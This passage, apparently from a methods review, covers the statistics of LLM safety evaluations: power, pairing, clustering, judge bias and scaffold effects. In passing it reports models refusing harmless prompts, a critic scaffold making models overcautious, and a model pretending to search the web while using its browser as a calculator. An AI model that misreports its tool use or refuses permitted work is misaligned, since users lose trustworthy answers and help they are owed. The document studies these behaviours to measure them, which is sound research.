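| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59.2% |

The simulated values for the smaller tests are one or two points lower, probably because the bell curve fits poorly when each model has only a few failures. Kaur gives about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, or 4,670 with a two-sided test, and both numbers agree with the formula.

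The names in the table are a little misleading. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them, so a 1% harm rate has no meaning there. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Kaur points out both facts. The figures are best read as the power of any test with that many prompts. Her calculation also assumes that each model answers different prompts. If both answered the same ones, about 1,340 prompts would be enough in the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails. With less overlap in failures, the number rises towards 3,679.

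Kaur mainly argues that safety tests are more useful than some critics claim, provided that the harm isn't too rare. A model with an unsafe rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to get through the 520 prompts in AdvBench without a failure as a model with a rate of 1%, so a perfect score is good evidence for the lower rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a perfect score is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. At a true rate of 0.1%, a model would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

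### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A 2024 comparison shows how much can depend on a few hundred prompts. OpenAI researchers reported that their reasoning model o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results on two public tests were enough to support this claim when o1 was compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI paper showed these results in a figure, so Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels.

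| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful prompts), automatic scoring | 274 safe (87.5%) | 247 safe (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human scoring | 92% safe | 90% safe | 0.38 |
| XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | 232 answered (92.8%) | 222 answered (88.8%) | 0.12 |

The claim holds only if both differences are real, and the one on XSTest was not significant. On StrongREJECT, o1's advantage shrank from almost 9 points to 2 when people rather than a model scored the responses. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original finding sound because OpenAI also had larger internal tests. Outsiders don't have access to those tests, so they can't confirm the finding.

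In their reanalysis, Beyer and colleagues treated the two models' results as separate samples even though both models answered the same prompts, presumably because they had only the totals. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If both models failed on at least 13 of the same prompts, no more than 20 prompts were discordant (failed by only one model), and McNemar's exact test would give a p value below 0.05. With fewer shared failures, the p value would be above 0.05. The published totals don't show how many failures were shared, so they can't be used to determine whether the difference on XSTest was significant.

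The test was also too small for p = 0.12 to count as evidence of no difference. If the true gap were 4 points, an unpaired test with 250 prompts per model would detect it only about a third of the time.

### More items, pairing and pooling

The obvious remedy is a larger test. According to Beyer and colleagues, common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use just 40 or 50 of them. With 40 prompts per model and separate lists, a drop from 94% has to reach about 22 points before a test has 80% power to detect it. With 100 prompts it has to reach about 13 points, and with 500 about 5. (One published battery of 35 questions can detect only drops of 11 to 23 points.)

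Tests are often small because running them takes a lot of compute. GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt at its default settings. But many comparisons, including the company's, need only one response per request, so adding a few hundred requests takes little compute. Beyer and colleagues suggest that every new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

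Pairing reduces the required sample further. The company needs about 610 shared requests to detect its 3-point drop with 80% power, compared with about 1,210 per model on separate lists. A very small paired test still has little power, though. McNemar's exact test can't give a two-sided p value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items, and at the company's discordance rate, 100 requests produce only seven on average. Even with the mid-p test, which needs at least five discordant items, the power with 100 requests would be about 16%.

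Evaluators can also pool several small tests. Suppose the company tests five categories of harm with 100 requests each, and in each category the variant loses five refusals and gains two. Each category alone gives p = 0.45. Together the five categories have 25 losses and 10 gains in 500 requests, which gives p = 0.017.

Bowyer and colleagues object that questions from different subtasks are not draws from a single population, so each subtask needs its own analysis. They are right if the company wants to know the drop in each category, since the pooled result could come from one category alone. If the company also wants to know the average drop over this particular mix of requests, it can pool the tests, but it has to include every test it ran, even those without significant results. Pooling only the significant ones would combine several exaggerated estimates into one that looks precise.

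For very rare harms, improving a test may help more than lengthening it. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which experts keep adapting their attacks, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign would be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need to produce about 4,400 responses, all harmless, to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

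But someone first has to measure those success rates by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model is useless for telling unsafe models from acceptable ones. A hundred attempts within one campaign count as a single trial, because the experts base each attempt on the last.

### Replaying real conversations

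Developers with many users can also draw test items from past conversations. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next response, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of bad responses is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

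Simulating deployment from existing conversations solves part of the sample size problem because no new conversations have to be collected. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Many of the rates it forecast were between 1 and 100 per 100,000 responses, which is far too low to measure with 500 prompts. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for conventional evaluations.

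OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

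In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in seven.

This comparison also uses a small sample. The two methods differ in only five of the 13 cases, all in favour of deployment simulation, and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06. Three of the five concern extremist content, where the usual test found no unsafe responses from either model and so predicted no change. Over all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16. Deployment simulation was right in six of the eight cases where they differed (p = 0.29). The cases also aren't independent, because the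 same categories appear up to three times.

Williams and colleagues preregistered statistical tests comparing forecasts of the rates for GPT-5.4, and the results were mixed. Deployment simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). It beat forecasts based on the usual test (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. They had revised their forecasts after the model's release, though before any of them had looked at the outcomes, and they corrected two errors after seeing the data. Both corrections made their method look worse, and they publish the results from every stage.

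Their most useful finding for comparing deployment settings is that most of the largest forecasting errors came from the way they ran the model in simulation. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulated environment and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. Because the model and the conversations came from the same deployment, any large difference had to come from the way they ran the model. Without these differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

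Even that many conversations are too few to measure the rarest harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 600,000 responses without the behaviour, by the rule of three. The study also left out business customers, programmers who use the models through the API, and conversations with attached files. Users may behave differently once a new model can do new things. The grader also has to recognise misbehaviour, and recognising deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning.

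Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private data, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The company could replay its own users' conversations through both the original and the variant, but most of them would contain no harmful request. If one in 1,000 does, it would need roughly 610,000 conversations to get the 610 harmful requests that its comparison requires. It could instead filter for likely harmful requests, test mostly those, and weight the results to match real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method. The company should also run both models in the same simulated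 environment, so that some errors affect both equally and cancel when it subtracts one rate from the other.

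## Variation from repeated runs, related prompts and automated judges

A test can collect thousands of responses but provide little independent information. In Kanke's study of misleading rhetoric, each model gave 1,200 responses under each framing, but these covered only 80 claims, each put into three templates and repeated five times. A model that refuses to defend a flat Earth once will probably refuse the next time too, so the second response adds little. Counting all 1,200 responses as independent therefore produces a confidence interval that is too narrow.

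### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview whole households instead of unrelated people. They use the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of m items,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. It is 0 if the paraphrases of a question are no more alike than unrelated questions, and 1 if they always give the same result. The number of responses divided by the design effect is the number of independent items they are worth.

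If a test has 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and responses to paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The 180 responses then carry as much information as about 51 independent items. Writing ten times as many paraphrases would raise this effective sample size only to 59, and no number of them could raise it above 60. Adding 30 new questions in six paraphrases each would double it from 51 to about 103.

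Suppose the company's 500 harmful requests were 100 requests in five wordings each. In a paired comparison, the design effect depends on the correlation between wordings in the change from one model to the other (a refusal lost, gained or neither), not in the scores themselves. If that correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the paired standard error would grow from 1.18 to 2.04 percentage points. The interval for the 3-point drop would run from −1.0 to 7.0 and include zero. The p value of 0.017 would also be wrong, because McNemar's test treats the 35 discordant requests as independent.

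### Clustered standard errors and resampling

An analyst doesn't need to know ρ to correct the standard error. The ordinary formula takes each item's deviation from the average drop, squares it and adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds the deviations within each group first and then squares the group totals:

clustered standard error = √( Σ (total deviation of the group)² ) / n,

where n is still the number of items. If the variant loses its refusal on all five wordings of one request, they contribute about 5 to the ordinary sum but about 25 to the clustered one. If it loses one wording and gains another, the two changes cancel. Miller's guide recommends this correction whenever questions come in related groups.

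Resampling by question uses simulation to account for the dependence between responses to the same question. With 30 questions, the analyst draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every response to each question drawn. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, calculates the drop each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual responses instead would treat responses to the same question as independent.

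Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. One small model answered every problem many times, and Qiu drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems each from the results, varying the number of templates.

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% interval contains the true score | Interval from resampling templates contains it |
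|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13 or 14 points wide in every row, although the real uncertainty more than tripled. Resampling helped a lot but was still not enough with 10 templates, because so few groups give a poor estimate of how much groups differ.

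Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot test or results for earlier models, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates and a correlation of 0.74, this made the interval 2.8 times as wide, and it then contained the true score 93% of the time. Teams can also use these figures to plan a test. For a standard deviation of at most 4 points, 50 templates with two problems each are enough, but 20 templates with five each are not. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

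On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was much lower, at about 0.04. Results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how precise a test of a typical new system would be. Neither benchmark measures safety, and Qiu studied single scores, not differences between two settings. A safety team would have to measure the correlation on its own requests, but it should be wary of any list of a thousand prompts built from a few jailbreak templates.

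### Running the same test again

Responses to the same repeated prompt are the most closely related. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of words is). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all receive the same label.

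For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These rates are slightly inflated because the majority includes the run being checked. A single run's safety rate is off by less than 7.5 points because many of the disagreements cancel out. The disagreements matter more for individual requests, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Among the combinations of model and prompt that produced compliance at least once, the median number of attempts needed was two.

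Responses varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the randomness. Llama gave five identical responses to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Rounding errors in the hardware probably caused the variation. Labels were unstable for 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm, although Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, which is a rough method.

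Repeated runs show how much of a comparison is noise of this kind. Suppose the company runs its original model twice and finds that 20 of the 500 requests change between refusal and compliance, and that the variant is equally changeable. Randomness alone would then produce about 20 of the 35 discordant requests. In the paired calculation, it accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.069 per request. With k runs of each model, the standard error is

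√( (0.029 + 0.04 / k) / 500 ).

The standard error is 1.18 points with one run and 0.86 with five. Even with unlimited runs it would be 0.76, because the effect of quantization varies between requests and the company has only 500 requests. If the company used the same 2,500 responses per model to cover 2,500 different requests, the standard error would be 0.53 points. Repeated runs are the better choice only if the company can't get new requests or cares about these 500 in particular.

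Some studies repeat a test and compare only the averages of the runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results for 5,000 problems but tested equivalence on averages from three runs. With so few values, the standard deviation is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. An equivalence test therefore has to use an interval of 2.13 standard errors on each side (2.92 if it pairs the runs) instead of 1.645, so it has less power than a test on the individual problems.

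Such a test can also understate the uncertainty. If all three runs use the same problems and those problems happen to favour one condition, every run's average will favour it, and the spread between runs won't reflect this. The solution is to average each problem's results across runs and then compare the two conditions problem by problem, which gives 5,000 differences instead of three.

### Calibrating a safety test

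Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a safety test the way a laboratory checks a scale: by weighing the same object twice, then weighing objects of known weight, and stating the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan ran the equivalent checks with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't.

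The test has three parts. The first has 30 questions about whether the model would decline resources or access that its task doesn't require (self-interest). The second has 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified (oversight). Each question in these two parts appears in six paraphrases. The third part has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether each answer is "aligned". Kaplan resamples whole questions to calculate his intervals.

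To check the significance test, he asked every model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference between the sets is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of 40 models, which matches the expected rate of 5%.

| Source of variation | How Kaplan measured it | Result for self-interest |
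|---|---|---|
| Questions | Compared intervals with and without grouping | Design effects of 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Sampling randomness | Asked the same model twice | Typical difference of 3 points |
| Training seed | Repeated the fully harmful fine-tuning with a new seed | Drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 30.6 and 25.3 for Llama |
| Server | Ran the unmodified model on different servers | Differences of up to about 3 points |
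| Judge | Scored 600 replies twice | Same label 98.5% of the time |

The server differences are as large as the company's whole drop, which is a good reason to run both models on the same server. The design effect was 0.9 where fine-tuning had not detectably changed the answers and 3.0 where it had changed them most. This makes sense because, unlike random changes, a real change in how a model handles a question carries over from one paraphrase to the next.

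In a comparison of single replies, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' replies accounted for most of the rest. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Repeating the same questions would help less than adding new ones, because he already had 12 replies per question and a design effect of 3.0 implies that differences between questions made up nearly three quarters of the remaining uncertainty.

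#### The minimum detectable drop

Kaplan states the test's precision as the smallest true change it would detect 80% of the time. That change is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for 80% power. For 90% power, the smallest detectable change is 16% larger.

For the company, the minimum detectable drop is 2.8 × 1.18 = 3.3 points. The 3-point drop it observed is slightly smaller but still significant, because it exceeds the significance threshold of 2.3 points.

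Kaplan's minimum detectable drops, in percentage points, come from comparisons in which he found little or no change:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful examples in the prompt against correct ones | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct-advice training against unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
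| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: correct-advice training against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The smallest drop detectable with the 30 self-interest questions is about 3 points in the Qwen comparison and 11 in the Llama comparison. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little, while Llama gives it only about 63% of the time. The 35 harmful requests are too few for almost any practical purpose, because a report that found "no change" with them could have missed a 15-point rise in compliance.

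#### Known doses of harmful training

To check that the test detects real changes, Kaplan created some. He fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The reference was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This matters because fine-tuning on correct advice seemed to weaken refusals by itself, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. (He had not planned these two comparisons in advance.)

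| Harmful share of training | Drop in aligned self-interest answers, Qwen with reasoning on | Qwen with reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

After training with 75% harmful answers, Qwen's rate of aligned answers fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on (95% interval −1.4 to 3.2) and by 30.4 points with reasoning off (21.2 to 39.7). Both tests used the same model weights. With reasoning on, the model would have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, but that result would not have applied to an operator who switches reasoning off to save money.

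The gap is far too large to be explained by differences between servers or training seeds. A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain it either, although Qwen started with 97% of its answers aligned with reasoning on and 88% with it off. The share of answers that were not aligned rose to about 1.3 times its starting level with reasoning on and 3.5 times with it off. The pattern was the same on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, where Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

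In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, even a little reasoning hid most of the change. The drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning (roughly a paragraph or two). Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to influence the answer again. He hasn't determined which explanation is correct.

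The study covers two small models in a chat format, and Kaplan changed them deliberately, so the results may not carry over to larger models or ordinary updates. He tested most doses with a single training run. With reasoning on, he discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden part of the drop. The scores also depend heavily on one automated classifier. An AI assistant checked 60 of its labels, and Kaplan checked 20 of those. The classifier had trouble with replies based on a misreading of the question, but excluding them only reduced the drop from 30.4 points to 27.5.

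### When judge errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect, or more capable than the model it scores, because its biases cancel when it scores both settings in the same way. This is mostly right. Let s be the share of safe responses that a judge marks as safe, and f the share of unsafe responses that it wrongly marks as safe. If the true safety rate is p, the judge reports s × p + f × (1 − p). When s and f are the same in both settings,

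reported drop = (s − f) × true drop.

A judge that catches 98% of harmful answers (s) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (f) would report a true 3-point drop as 2.6 points. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught only 77% of known harmful answers and raised no false alarms on known correct ones. If those rates held for his models' answers, the classifier marked 54% as harmful after training on entirely harmful data when the true share was about 70%.

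The judge's errors don't cancel if they differ between the two settings, a concern Abbas and colleagues raised about quantized models. Suppose the company's two models were equally safe, at 94%, but the variant phrased its refusals more curtly and the judge misclassified 3% of them as compliance. The measured safety rate would drop by 2.8 points, almost all of the drop the company observed. A new system prompt or scaffold could cause the same problem by changing the length or style of responses.

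Testing a model against itself can't reveal this problem, because both sets of answers come from the same model and the judge's errors are bound to be equal. To find out whether the errors are also equal for the original and the variant, people have to read responses from both without knowing which model wrote them.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Arawjo shows that automated judges can agree fairly well with human raters and still produce a misleading significance test. Six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. On a random subset, the average of their scores agreed with human scores with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. But the judges were more generous on some topics than on others, so a test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). With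 trained raters' scores for all the essays, the difference was not significant (p = 0.47).

Higher agreement doesn't prevent false alarms. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, the false-alarm rate was about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement measures whether the judge is usually right about individual items, but a comparison depends on whether its errors are biased the same way in both settings. With enough items, even a small difference in errors between the settings becomes statistically significant.

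His software package, evalstats, uses a method called prediction-powered inference to correct for this. People label a random subset of the items in both settings, and in its simplest form the corrected estimate is

corrected drop = judge's drop on all items + (human drop − judge's drop) on the labelled items.

If the judge found a 3-point drop over all 500 requests, but on 100 labelled requests it found a 4-point drop and people found a 2-point drop, the method would subtract the 2-point overestimate and give a corrected drop of 1 point. The method also widens the interval to account for the small number of items people labelled. On the essays, the method gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random subsets, 5% of them produced a false positive.

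The correction can also uncover a real difference. In an example with synthetic data, a judge that preferred long answers found no difference between a chatbot's usual style and a plainer, shorter one. With 15 human labels per style, the corrected estimate favoured the plain style by 1.4 points out of 25 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.3), close to the true value of 1.5.

Correcting for the judge costs precision. If people label N_lab of N items, and ρ here stands for the correlation between human and judge results, the labels are worth about

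N_lab / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab / N) )

human labels. For the company, 100 labelled requests and a ρ² of 0.4 are worth about 147, and the corrected drop would have a margin of error of roughly 4 points on either side. For a paired comparison, ρ should describe the item-by-item changes, which judges may get wrong more often than they get plain refusals wrong.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Thirty labels are too few for a safety test because, at the company's rates, 30 random requests would contain about two discordant ones, hardly enough to learn how the judge errs on them. The company has only 1,000 short responses in total, so it could have people read them all and use the judge for larger tests.

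### Changing the judge

If the company scored its original model in spring and the variant in autumn, the judge may have changed in between. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. The published counts imply that Llama labelled 87.0% of them as refusals and Claude 80.4%. Counting partial answers as refusals narrows the gap, to 94.4% against 91.7%, but it is still almost the same size as the gap in the company's example.

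Updating a judge model to a newer version can cause the same problem. Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three judge models on proposals for machine learning research, not on safety. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma judge seemed stricter on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on a larger pool the difference could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific explanation for each.

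Adding a constant to the scores can correct a judge that has become uniformly stricter or more lenient, but not one that ranks the responses differently or no longer distinguishes between them. When Zhang and Yang fitted a general rule for converting old scores into new ones, it accounted for less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals. They suggest scoring about 200 responses from a fixed set with both versions of the judge before trusting the new version.

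The judge's instructions have to stay the same too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. It also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's verdict changes without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks, none of which concerned safety. The effect was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5.

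The company can avoid most of these problems by saving every response. When it switches to a new judge, it can rescore both models' saved responses and recalculate the drop. If the drop is 3 points with the old judge and zero with the new one, people should read the responses on which the judges disagree before the company decides whether to replace the model.

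## Why averages mislead: agent scaffolds and quantized models

Suppose the company's 500 harmful requests fall into ten categories of 50. The variant loses nine refusals on weapons, eight on self-harm and six on fraud, and gains eight in total across the other seven categories. The overall refusal rate still drops by 3 points, but the rate on weapons requests drops by 18. Published comparisons often average over benchmarks and models as well, so they can hide even larger changes.

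### The scaffold study

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, compares six leading models in four settings, using the versions available in February 2026. In the direct setting, the model receives only the question. With the ReAct scaffold, it reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. With map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers. Gringras revised the study on 1 October 2026, and many of the numbers changed.

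Every model answered the same items from four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions that test for social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. Another 500 questions test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The last 500 prompts come from XSTest and OR-Bench, and a model should answer 375 of them and refuse 125.

This design produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were answers to the sycophancy questions that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a careful study can therefore attribute responses to the wrong model.

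He registered his hypotheses, main analysis and 2-point equivalence margin before collecting the data. He lists several ways he later departed from the plan. For example, he added a sixth model, changed the statistical method, and replaced the original sycophancy questions after realising that they tested factual knowledge about AI. He kept the old questions as a control.

| Setting | Pooled safety rate | Drop (95% interval) | Cohen's h | One extra unsafe response in |
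|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.2) | 0.02 | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.5) | 0.02 | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1) | 0.16 | 14 |

The ReAct and multi-agent drops are both statistically significant (p = 0.017) and equivalent to zero within the 2-point margin. On average, these scaffolds probably make a real difference that is too small to matter. The map-reduce drop is far outside the margin and adds one unsafe response in every 14, but its Cohen's h of 0.16 is below the threshold for a "small" effect.

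Gringras discloses that he built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, so small choices about prompts or about how the software reads answers may favour that model. He used the same code and prompts for every model and published the code. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points and remains highly significant, but the ReAct and multi-agent drops are no longer significant. Opus lost more under map-reduce than any other model, so the software did not protect it there. Gringras still wants someone to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

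### What pooling concealed

The multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test only because large changes cancelled out.

| Change in safety rate (points) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The pooled result weights each benchmark by its number of items. If BBQ had contained twice as many questions, the multi-agent scaffold would have shown an average drop of about 2.4 points and failed the equivalence test, with no change to the scaffold. ReAct's average also hides a drop of 5.2 points on one benchmark. Only four of the 12 combinations in the table are equivalent within 2 points.

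The BBQ result is itself an average of two opposite changes. Each BBQ question comes with a short passage about two people. The passage contains the answer in clear questions but not in ambiguous ones, where the model should say that it can't tell. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous questions and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on clear ones. The critic probably made the models too reluctant to name either person. In a separate experiment, Gringras told models more and more forcefully to check their answers for bias, and the share of clear questions they answered with "unknown" rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Most of the 7.6-point drop in average accuracy therefore seems to come from excessive caution, though a reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the models had become more prejudiced.

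The XSTest and OR-Bench score can rise even when a model complies with more harmful requests, because harmless prompts make up three quarters of the benchmark. The score rose by 6.7 points under map-reduce, partly because models refused fewer harmless prompts. GPT-5.2, for instance, wrongly refused 37.1% of them, down from 57.1% in the direct setting. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, so it failed to refuse 21 of the 125 harmful prompts instead of seven.

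### Models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce hardly changed the average resistance to sycophancy, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models changed much more.

| Model | Sycophancy resistance, direct | With map-reduce | Change | Change over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −15.1 |
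| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | excluded | excluded | | +0.8 |

The changes for Opus and Llama 4 are more than five standard errors from zero, too large to attribute to chance. Map-reduce makes Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so, which means the average is wrong for both. The pooled drop of 7.3 points over all benchmarks has the same weakness, because two models lost about 15 points, two lost 6 or 7, and two hardly changed.

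One possible explanation, according to Gringras, is that the sub-questions models wrote under map-reduce sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions from the description that begins each sycophancy question. Opus's sub-questions repeated these details on half the questions, and Llama 4's on a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing with the user on 18.7% of the questions with this repetition and 46.0% of those without it. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Llama 4 also started at 11%, so it had far more room to rise than to fall.

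Averages can also mislead about which model is safest. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest direct safety rate in the study, 89.6% compared with 85.2% for Opus. But Gemini's average leaves out the sycophancy questions, on which every model did badly. On the three benchmarks that both models completed, Opus scores about 94%.

Scaffolds can have large effects even though the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Such percentages are usually tiny for yes-or-no results. In the company's example, quantization raises harmful responses by half but explains only about 0.3% of the variation. The 0.5% also describes only the average effect of a scaffold, while DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst settings.

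Gringras also estimated how reliably one combined safety score would rank the models if someone used different benchmarks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The study included too few models and benchmarks to establish whether a combined score is useless or quite good, which is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on one.

### Lost answer options

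Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce handles such questions badly. When a model splits a question into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the answer options. Each sub-question goes to a separate model call that receives nothing else, and only the final call receives the original question with its options. Gringras traced 150 original questions and found option markers in 75 of them, but in only eight of 423 sub-questions.

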